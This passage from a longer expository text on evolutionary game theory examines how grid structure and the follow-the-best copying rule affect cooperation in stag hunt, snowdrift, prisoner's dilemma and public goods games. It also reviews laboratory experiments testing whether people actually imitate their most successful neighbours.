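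Under the follow-the-best rule, grids with six or eight neighbours produced almost full cooperation in the stag hunt. They also raised cooperation in the snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma by more than any other combination of network and copying rule in the study. Harmony games ended in cooperation with or without a grid. *Evolutionary game theory* adds that, as the number of neighbours rose, the effect of random networks grew in the stag hunt and snowdrift games but shrank in the prisoner's dilemma.

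The most important border on the map was the one at which a straight front stops advancing. With eight neighbours it is T = S + 5/3, as derived earlier. With six, an edge cooperator earns 4 + 2S and the defector opposite earns 2T, so it is T = S + 2. The position of these lines gives the share of each square in which a straight front of cooperators advances:

| Game | Six neighbours | Eight neighbours |
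|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 100% | 100% |
| Stag hunt | 100% | 94% |
| Snowdrift | 100% | 94% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 50% | 22% |

An advancing front of cooperators does not guarantee full cooperation when T is above 1, because defectors can still win at corners or survive in lines. These obstacles mostly disappear in the stag hunt.

### Why the stag hunt changes most

Take the game with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, which Roca and colleagues used to illustrate how clusters grow. In a well-mixed population x* is 0.65, so cooperation spreads only if more than 65% of players already cooperate. At a straight front on the eight-neighbour grid, the totals are:

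```
8      8      8      8      8       cooperators, one row back
3.05   3.05   3.05   3.05   3.05    cooperators at the edge
1.95   1.95   1.95   1.95   1.95    defectors at the edge
0      0      0      0      0       defectors, one row back
```

Defectors at the edge earn less than the cooperators facing them, so they switch to cooperating and the front advances one row per round. Roca and colleagues started this game with a third of players cooperating, about half the share a well-mixed population needs for cooperation to spread, and the clusters of cooperators still grew steadily across the grid.

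An edge cooperator has five cooperating neighbours out of eight, or 62.5%, which is below the 65% needed in a well-mixed population. It earns 3.05, and would earn 5 × 0.65 = 3.25 if it defected against the same neighbours. But under the rule it copies whichever neighbour earns most. The defectors next to it have only three cooperating neighbours each and earn 1.95, while the cooperators behind it earn 8, so it keeps cooperating.

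*Promotion of cooperation on networks* (2009) studies players who reason about their own payoffs instead of copying a neighbour. Under its rule, called myopic best response, each player picks the strategy that would give it the higher payoff against its neighbours' current choices. At this front, the edge cooperators would all defect and the front would retreat. In a prisoner's dilemma, every player would defect at the first opportunity.

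The border also shows how much the grid helps cooperation. If half the players cooperate at the start, a well-mixed population reaches full cooperation when T < 1 + S, which covers half of the stag hunt square. On the grid, a straight front of cooperators advances in 94% of the square. If a third cooperate at the start, the well-mixed population reaches full cooperation in 25% of the square, but the front still advances in 94%. On a grid with four neighbours, a 2×2 block of cooperators grows when T < 2 + 2S, which covers 75% of the square.

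Established clusters are also safer than in the prisoner's dilemma. When T is below 1, a defector earns at most 8T, which is less than the 8 earned by a cooperator whose eight neighbours all cooperate. That cooperator and its neighbours therefore keep cooperating forever, whatever surrounds them. A 3×3 block of cooperators present at the start never shrinks, even in the corner of the square where fronts stand still.

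Thin lines of defectors persist between clusters in the prisoner's dilemma, but here they usually disappear from the ends inward. The defector at the end of a line has seven cooperating neighbours and earns 7T, while the cooperators just beyond it earn 7 + S. With the payoffs above, that is 4.55 against 6.35, so the end defector switches, and then the next one does. A few defectors remain when T is close to 1. A lone defector keeps defecting if 8T is more than 7 + S, for example when T = 0.95 and S = −0.5, although it cannot turn any neighbours into defectors.

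A grid also helps cooperators in the stag hunt when copying involves chance. Roca and colleagues found this benefit under every rule they compared, though it was much smaller under the payoff-proportional rule. With the replicator rule, the border between cooperation and defection shifted with the starting share of cooperators, because ragged fronts do not advance at a fixed threshold.

Hauert's earlier survey found a less favourable result for rules that involve chance. These rules evened out the starting conditions, so a grid helped cooperators when they started at 20% of the population but hurt them when they started at 80%. Roca and colleagues dispute this because they found gains from all their starting shares, but those were one third, one half and two thirds, none as high as 80%. A well-mixed population that starts with 80% cooperators reaches full cooperation in most stag hunts, so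 a grid can add little cooperation and may reduce it. Both findings could therefore be correct, although Hauert's short runs make his the weaker evidence.

### The dispute over the snowdrift game

Results for the snowdrift game seem to contradict one another. In 1996, Killingback and Doebeli reported that a grid reduced the share of hawks, and so increased cooperation. On the eight-neighbour grid, Hauert's survey found gains for doves when T was roughly between 1 and 2, but large losses when T was above 2. With four neighbours, it found mostly losses. In 2004, Hauert and Doebeli concluded that spatial structure often inhibits cooperation in this game.

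The 2004 paper varied one quantity. If shovelling costs c in total, two cooperators split the cost, and a clear road is worth b to each driver, then the rescaled payoffs are

T = 1 + c/(2b − c) and S = 2 − T

A well-mixed population then settles at a cooperating share of 2 − T. On the grid, cooperators exceeded this share only at low costs, and they died out at high costs.

Doebeli and Hauert attribute the difference from the prisoner's dilemma to the shape of clusters. In the snowdrift game the best response is to do the opposite of one's neighbours, so cooperators form thin branches instead of compact blocks, and defectors exploit them along a long boundary. Roca and colleagues object that the two games meet at S = 0, where neither the payoffs nor the well-mixed outcome changes abruptly, so the behaviour of clusters should not change abruptly there either. The weak prisoner's dilemma, in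 which Nowak and May found large gains in cooperation, lies almost exactly on that border.

Killingback and Doebeli, like Nowak and May, used the follow-the-best rule, while Hauert and Doebeli used a version of the replicator rule. *Evolutionary game theory* compares the two rules on the same eight-neighbour grid with S = 2 − T. Under both, the grid raised cooperation at low T and lowered it at high T. The switch came at about T = 1.7 under the follow-the-best rule and about T = 1.15 under the replicator rule, so between those values the grid raised cooperation under the first rule and lowered it under the second.

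### A snowdrift front

The game with T = 1.4 and S = 0.6 lies in that range. A well-mixed population settles at 60% cooperators. At a straight front, the totals are:

```
8     8     8     8     8      cooperators, one row back
6.8   6.8   6.8   6.8   6.8    cooperators at the edge
4.2   4.2   4.2   4.2   4.2    defectors at the edge
0     0     0     0     0      defectors, one row back
```

Cooperators advance under either rule, but more slowly and less evenly under the replicator rule. The rules differ mainly in what happens to a defector inside a cluster. The defector has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 11.2, while each neighbour earns 7.6.

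Under the follow-the-best rule, all eight neighbours copy the lone defector, forming a 3×3 block of defectors. The block's corners earn 7 and its sides 4.2. Each of these eight touches a cooperator that earns at least 7.2, so all eight switch back to cooperating. The number of defectors therefore alternates between one and nine.

Under the replicator rule, each neighbour has about a 4% chance of copying the defector in a round, so at least one copies it in about 28% of rounds. If one neighbour switches, the two defectors earn 9.8 each, still more than any cooperator, so neither switches to cooperation and both can be copied. Because copying is slow, defectors can spread out through the cluster without crowding one another enough to lose their advantage.

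Roca and colleagues argue that random copying has this effect because players at the edges of clusters meet a higher share of cooperators than the overall share. In the stag hunt, this can raise the share they meet above x* and convert nearby defectors. In the snowdrift game, these players stop switching once the share they meet reaches x*, at which point the overall share is below x*. Not all players can meet a higher share than the overall one, because every cooperator on a grid has the same number of neighbours, so the average share of cooperators in a neighbourhood equals the overall share.

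### Where the gain ends

Counting payoffs shows why the follow-the-best rule stops helping at higher T. With S = 2 − T and eight neighbours, three advantages disappear in turn:

| When T rises above | What changes |
|---|---|
| 8/5 = 1.6 | A defector at a corner earns 5T, more than any cooperator, and converts its neighbours |
| 16/9 ≈ 1.78 | A lone cooperator earns 8S, less than the T earned by the defectors around it, and no longer spreads |
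| 11/6 ≈ 1.83 | A straight front of cooperators no longer advances |

The crossover at about 1.7 falls between the first two thresholds. The second threshold has no counterpart in the prisoner's dilemma, where a lone cooperator always dies. Hauert's finding of losses above T = 2 fits the same kind of count, since a defector then needs only four cooperating neighbours to earn more than any cooperator.

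Doebeli and Hauert say the harmful effect of space is robust to changes in neighbourhood size and copying rule, and EvoLudo makes a similar claim about timing and grid shape. The comparison in *Evolutionary game theory* contradicts the claim about copying rules. *Hawks and Doves on Small-World Networks* had also compared the follow-the-best rule with two rules involving chance, on grids and on networks with some long-distance links. According to Roca and colleagues' summary of that work, space could help or harm cooperation, depending on the copying rule and on T, and to a lesser extent on timing.

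Under the follow-the-best rule, timing mattered mainly in snowdrift games with S below about 0.3 and T above 5/3. Many of these games lie between T = (3 + S)/2 and T = S + 5/3, where a straight front advances only if the players along it switch together. Timing probably matters less at larger S because lone cooperators can then spread.

### Public goods games

Many dilemmas involve groups instead of pairs. Doebeli and Hauert describe a typical public goods experiment in which six people receive $10 each and can put money into a common pool. The experimenter triples the pool and divides it equally among all six. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with $30, but each dollar returns only 50 cents to the person who gave it.

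On a grid, the groups usually overlap as in the experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues, with one group centred on each player. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (2013) presents this as the basic set-up. With eight neighbours, each player belongs to nine groups of nine. A cooperator contributes 1 to each group's pool, which is multiplied by r and shared equally among the group. *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* (2022) applies the follow-the-best rule, among others, to a game of this kind on networks.

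The counting method still works, but a player's payoff now depends on players two steps away. At a long straight front, the totals are:

| Player | Contributions to its nine groups | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator one row back | 72 | 8r − 9 |
| Cooperator at the edge | 54 | 6r − 9 |
| Defector at the edge | 27 | 3r |

Cooperators advance if r is above 3 and retreat if it is below 1.8. Between those values the front stands still. In a well-mixed population, contributing benefits the contributor only if r is above 9, so the rule considerably lowers the r needed for cooperation to spread.

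Small clusters need a higher r to grow than long fronts do. In an isolated 3×3 block, the cooperator in the middle of a side earns 42r/9 − 9, and the defector opposite earns 21r/9. The block grows only if r is above 27/7, or about 3.86, and it dies if r is below 81/28, or about 2.89. A 3×3 block and a long front have the same thresholds in the two-player games but not in this one, because here a small block's members share more of their groups with defectors. When r is between 3 and 3.86, cooperation can therefore depend on whether a larger block forms early on.

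Hauert (2006), in *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, studied group games with random copying. Each player formed a group of five with four of its eight neighbours, chosen at random. When every contribution was worth the same, cooperators survived only if a contribution's total benefit was more than about 2.5 times its cost, compared with 5 times in a well-mixed population.

Hauert also made each further contribution worth less than the one before, which turns the public goods game into a snowdrift game for groups. He chose three versions in which half of a well-mixed population would cooperate. When players on a grid followed a rule based on the replicator equation, the share of cooperators fell to about a third in the version where later contributions were worthless, stayed close to half in the second, and rose to a large majority in the third, where later contributions lost the least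 value. Under birth–death and death–birth updating, the grid raised cooperation in all three versions.

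## Do people copy their most successful neighbour?

In laboratory games, people seldom copy their most successful neighbour. Their choices depend more on how many neighbours cooperated, and on what they themselves did in the previous round, than on who earned most. This may be partly because a player who copies a successful cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma gives up points. Most of these experiments also found that keeping the same neighbours did not raise cooperation.

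### What copying costs the copier

At a straight front on the eight-neighbour grid with T = 1.6, an edge defector has three cooperating neighbours and earns 4.8. The cooperators opposite earn 5, so under the rule the defector switches. What it earns next depends on the other defectors along the edge:

| The edge defector's choice | The others keep defecting | The others switch too |
|---|---|---|
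| Keeps defecting | 4.8 | 8 |
| Switches to cooperation | 3 | 5 |

The player earns more by defecting, whatever the others do. The four payoffs rank in the order of a prisoner's dilemma, so the players along the front face that dilemma as a group as well as with each neighbour. The front advances only because they all switch to cooperating without working out that defecting would earn each of them more.

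The cooperator opposite earns 5 because five of its neighbours cooperate, and a defector who copies its strategy does not also get those neighbours. But if the whole row switches, each player earns 5 instead of 4.8, and then 8 one round later, when the front has moved past.

Under best response, the rule described earlier for the stag hunt, players compare their own two options instead of copying a neighbour. In a prisoner's dilemma they would all soon defect, so the cooperation in earlier sections depends entirely on copying. Takesue (2026) notes in *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas* that networks help cooperators under best response only in limited cases. In the snowdrift game, best response produces checkerboards of cooperators and defectors instead of large clusters.

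People can also do things that neither rule allows, such as remembering earlier rounds or cooperating in the hope that a neighbour will return the favour. An experiment therefore has to separate copying from reciprocity, habit and chance.

### Looking for copying in the laboratory

Kirchkamp and Nagel (2007), in *Naive learning and cooperation in network experiments*, tested for copying under conditions that favoured it. Players had no payoff table, so they had to infer the payoffs from what they learned after each round about their own and their neighbours' choices and earnings. In one treatment they saw each neighbour's earnings, and in another only the average earnings of the cooperators and of the defectors around them. The results were the same in both. Kirchkamp and Nagel fitted a learning model to the choices and concluded that simple copying of successful neighbours may be negligible.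 In some types of neighbourhood, players who met only their neighbours may have cooperated less than players in groups without spatial structure. An earlier version, *Local and group interaction in prisoners' dilemma experiments*, attributed behaviour to reinforcement learning, in which people repeat choices that have paid them well.

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, measured copying choice by choice. They divided 400 students into groups of 16, and each group played 25 rounds on a 4×4 grid with opposite edges joined, so that everyone had four neighbours. The payoffs rescale to T = 1.5 and S = −0.5. Players could see the choices and earnings of all four neighbours. In 15 groups they kept the same neighbours throughout, and in the other 10 they had new ones every round.

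In the groups with fixed neighbours, 62% of choices at the start matched the follow-the-best rule. A random choice between the two options would match it half the time, so Traulsen and colleagues assume that for every random choice that breaks the rule, another matches it by chance. On that assumption, the 38% of mismatches imply that 76% of early choices were random and only 24% were copying. Mismatches became about 4% less common each round and stood at roughly 15% by the end, which would put copying at about 70%. Copying may have risen less than this, because defection had spread by then, and a defector who keeps defecting among defectors also counts as a match.

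Players often changed strategy even when no neighbour used the other one. Defectors whose four neighbours all defected switched to cooperation 25% of the time, about ten times the mistake rate that nearly ended cooperation in the simulations at T = 1.85. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 28% of the time, though this is based on only 45 cases. These switches need not be random, since a cooperator in that position could earn €1.60 instead of €1.20 by defecting.

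Cooperation began at about 70% and declined in the same way whether players kept the same neighbours or had changing ones. Stable clusters of cooperators never formed. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) later reanalysed the data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* and found that players also revised their choices in the same way in both kinds of group.

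A grid of 16 players leaves little room for clusters, which might explain the result. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) came much closer to Nowak and May's model, with 169 students on a wrapped 13×13 grid. Each student had eight neighbours and could see their choices and earnings. The game was the weak prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 7 and 0 cents, so T was about 1.43, low enough for a 2×2 block of cooperators to grow under the follow-the-best rule. The students played 47 rounds in fixed positions, then 60 rounds with new neighbours each time, then 58 rounds in fixed positions again.

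In the first part, cooperation started above 50% and fell to about 20% after roughly 25 rounds. It stayed near 20% throughout the second part, and in the third it started at 32% and soon fell back. Grujić and colleagues also simulated the follow-the-best rule on the same grid with the same payoffs. Those runs ended with either no cooperation or nearly full cooperation, unlike the roughly 20% seen in the experiment.

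More than 70% of the students' choices matched the rule of copying the most successful neighbour. To see how much of that was luck, Grujić and colleagues moved the players to random positions on the grid in the data a thousand times, keeping each player's sequence of choices. The choices matched the rule about as often with these random neighbours as with the real ones. In a questionnaire afterwards, no student reported copying the best neighbour.

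In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) repeated the test with 1,229 school pupils and the same payoffs. They placed 625 pupils on a 25×25 grid with four neighbours each, and 604 on a network with hubs, where players had 2 to 16 neighbours. Cooperation started at about 60% and settled at about 30% in both groups. The largest payoff difference that players saw around them did not predict their next move.

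The 30% level of cooperation on the grid would not by itself count against the rule, because with four neighbours and T = 1.43 the rule also leaves cooperators in a minority, in a pattern that keeps changing. The lack of a link between earnings and choices is stronger evidence against it. The result for hubs is harder to interpret, because the pupils saw earnings per neighbour instead of total earnings. Szolnoki and colleagues showed in simulations that averaging payoffs in this way removes the advantage that hubs give cooperators.

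### Does seeing a neighbour's earnings matter?

In all the experiments above, players received some information about their neighbours' earnings. *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020) tested the effect of this information directly by withholding it from some players. In the experiment, 144 people played 50 rounds on 4×4 grids with fixed neighbours. Everyone knew the payoff table and saw their neighbours' choices, but only 80 people also saw their neighbours' earnings.

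Cooperation fell from about 50% at the start to between 30% and 40% later, following much the same course whether players' earnings were hidden or visible. In the fitted model, a payoff gap of ten points multiplied the odds of switching by about 1.3 when earnings were hidden and by about 1.9 when players could see them. Small gaps had almost no effect. Seeing earnings mainly made cooperators more likely to defect when a neighbour was doing much better.

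This is the best evidence that people copy success at all, but the statistical model treats each decision as independent, even though the sixteen players in a session influenced one another. Grujić and Lenaerts also point out that a player may react emotionally to inequality without deciding to imitate anyone. Even if the effect is copying, it resembles the Fermi rule, in which larger payoff gaps make a switch more likely, and not the follow-the-best rule, in which players copy the top earner however small the lead. Traulsen and colleagues found the same gradual relationship. The payoffs here rescale to T = 1.25 and S = −0.25. With these values, the follow-the-best rule predicts that cooperators become a majority on a large four-neighbour grid, but the players did not come close to that.

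### Moody conditional cooperation

Grujić and colleagues found a different pattern in their 169 students. Experiments with public goods games had already identified conditional cooperators, who cooperate more readily when others do. Most of the students were conditional cooperators whose willingness also depended on their own last move, a behaviour Grujić and colleagues call "moody".

In the third part of the experiment, students who had just cooperated were more than 50% likely to cooperate again if at least three of their eight neighbours had also cooperated, and the chance rose with each further cooperator. Students who had just defected were unlikely to cooperate, and the chance fell slightly as the number of cooperating neighbours rose. In the part with changing neighbours, even students who had just cooperated became less likely to continue when more of their neighbours had cooperated.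 This suggests that the cooperators in the third part were reciprocating, which has no point if the neighbours will be different next time.

Some of the dependence on a player's last move could reflect differences between people, since someone who has just cooperated is more likely to be cooperative by nature. Grujić and colleagues reduced this problem by separating out the players who nearly always made the same choice:

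| Type of player | First part | Third part |
|---|---|---|
| Always or mostly cooperated | 3 | 9 |
| Moody conditional cooperators | 125 | 91 |
| Always or mostly defected | 41 | 69 |

The three types earned about the same on average in the third part, so none had a clear reason to change. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same moody pattern on both of their networks, but also saw players move slowly and steadily towards defection.

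A grid helps cooperators much less if players are moody conditional cooperators. At a straight front, the follow-the-best rule keeps an edge cooperator cooperating because a cooperator one row back earns 8 points. A moody conditional cooperator ignores that payoff. With five cooperating neighbours it will probably cooperate again, but sooner or later it will defect. An edge defector has a small chance of switching to cooperation, and more cooperating neighbours do not raise that chance. The front therefore breaks down even at payoffs where the follow-the-best rule would make it advance.

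*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) tested this in a model. It mixed cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators in the proportions that the experiments suggested, and the level of cooperation was the same in a well-mixed population as on very different networks. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues then confirmed this prediction with their 1,229 pupils, though the model did not reproduce the slow decline in cooperation.

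### Payoffs that make a fixed network work

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argue that most earlier experiments used payoffs under which a network should not have been expected to help cooperation. Their condition, b/c > k, requires the ratio of benefit to cost to exceed the number of neighbours. They took it from the theory of copying with chance described earlier.

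In two experiments, players were placed on a ring and saw their neighbours' choices and total earnings after each round. In the first, 109 people at Yale University played 50 rounds with two neighbours and a benefit six times the cost. Cooperation stayed high when the neighbours were fixed and declined when they changed every round. In the second, 1,163 people played 15 rounds online, with two, four or six neighbours and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, 4 or 6. Cooperation stabilised and clusters of cooperators formed when the ratio was greater than the number of neighbours. In the other treatments, cooperation kept falling.

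The comparison below covers the experiments in which players knew the payoff table. For games other than donation games, the ratio is (T + R − S − P)/(T + P − R − S), which equals b/c in a donation game.

| Experiment | Neighbours | b/c or equivalent | Cooperation with fixed neighbours | With changing neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 4 | 3 | Fell from 70% | Fell in the same way |
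| Grujić and colleagues | 8 | 5.67 | Fell from above 50% to about 20% | About 20% throughout |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 4, or 2 to 16 | 5.67 | Fell from about 60% to about 30% | Low from the start |
| Rand and colleagues | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | Stable if b/c > k, otherwise fell | Fell even if b/c > k |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 4 | 5 | Fell from about 50% to 30–40% | Not tested |

Players also sometimes switched to a strategy that none of their neighbours was using. When b/c was greater than k, cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected only 5.1% of the time, compared with 14.1% in the other treatments. Defectors surrounded by defectors cooperated about 16% or 17% of the time in both cases. Rand and colleagues suggest that the rates of such switching were high in Traulsen's experiment because players correctly judged the game unfavourable to cooperation.

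These results support the idea that a fixed network can help people cooperate, but they do not support the follow-the-best rule. On a ring where each player has k/2 neighbours on either side, the defector at the edge of a long run of cooperators earns kb/2. An interior cooperator earns kb − kc, which is more if b/c > 2, whatever the value of k. The best cooperator that the edge defector touches has k − 1 cooperating neighbours, so the run grows if

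(k − 1)b − kc > kb/2

| Neighbours | Under the rule, a long run of cooperators holds if | It grows if |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | b/c > 2 | Never |
| 4 | b/c > 2 | b/c > 4 |
| 6 | b/c > 2 | b/c > 3 |

If people copied their most successful neighbour, cooperation should have spread with six neighbours and a b/c ratio of 4 or 6. Both treatments belong to the group in which cooperation declined, although Rand and colleagues analysed that group's decline as a whole. The Yale experiment cannot distinguish between this rule and b/c > k, because with two neighbours both give the same condition for cooperation to survive.

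Cooperation might also depend on b/c > k even if players copy no one. A cooperator with a single cooperating neighbour earns b − kc, which is positive exactly when b/c > k. Rand and colleagues suggest that people may keep cooperating as long as they do no worse than they would if everyone defected.

Three experiments met the condition without producing stable cooperation. Rand and colleagues offer explanations for two of them. Kirchkamp and Nagel's players had to experiment because they did not know the payoffs, and Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once, with pupils who may also have experimented more than adults. The third experiment, by Grujić and Lenaerts, came later and does not have these problems. But its ratio of 5 was only just high enough, since Rand and colleagues calculate that the ratio must exceed 4.99 when players have four neighbours and switch spontaneously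 5.1% of the time. Grujić and Lenaerts's fitted model implies that players switched about 29% of the time even when there was no payoff gap, so the theory would probably not have predicted stable cooperation there.

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) found in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* that cooperation stayed high when players could often change their links, because they dropped defectors and linked to cooperators. Cooperation failed when links could change only rarely.

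### Reproduction and slow cultural change

One defence of the rule is that it describes reproduction, as in Axelrod's second reading, rather than a student's decisions in an experiment. On that reading, the front defector's incentives are irrelevant because it makes no choice. Grujić and colleagues and Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues limit their conclusions to humans and mention microbes as a case where spatial structure may still matter. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) cites a 2013 experiment by Hol and colleagues in which spatial structure helped cooperation in a community of bacteria.

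Such evidence supports the idea that clusters protect cooperators, but it does not show that the most successful neighbour always wins. Births and deaths involve chance, so the random copying rules usually model reproduction better. A grid helps cooperators much less under those rules.

The other reading is cultural. Over years, people take up farming methods, business practices or manners from others who seem to do well, often without being able to calculate what a practice would earn them. Takesue writes that imitation rules can model both biological evolution and social learning. *When groups attract* describes imitation as a basic way culture passes between people, and cites experiments in which some people learn from success and others from what is common. People also tend to rely on whichever way of learning has better predicted their rewards.

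Laboratory games are a poor test of this reading. Most players can see from the payoff table that defecting pays more, so they have little to learn from a neighbour. Kirchkamp and Nagel withheld the table and still found little copying, which weakens this defence, but their players took part in a single experiment and could learn from their own results after every round. Where people revise a practice only every few years, others' success may be the best information they have. But they would seldom all revise it at the same time, so patterns that need synchronous updating, such as the lasting turnover at T between 8/5 and 5/3, are unlikely to appear.
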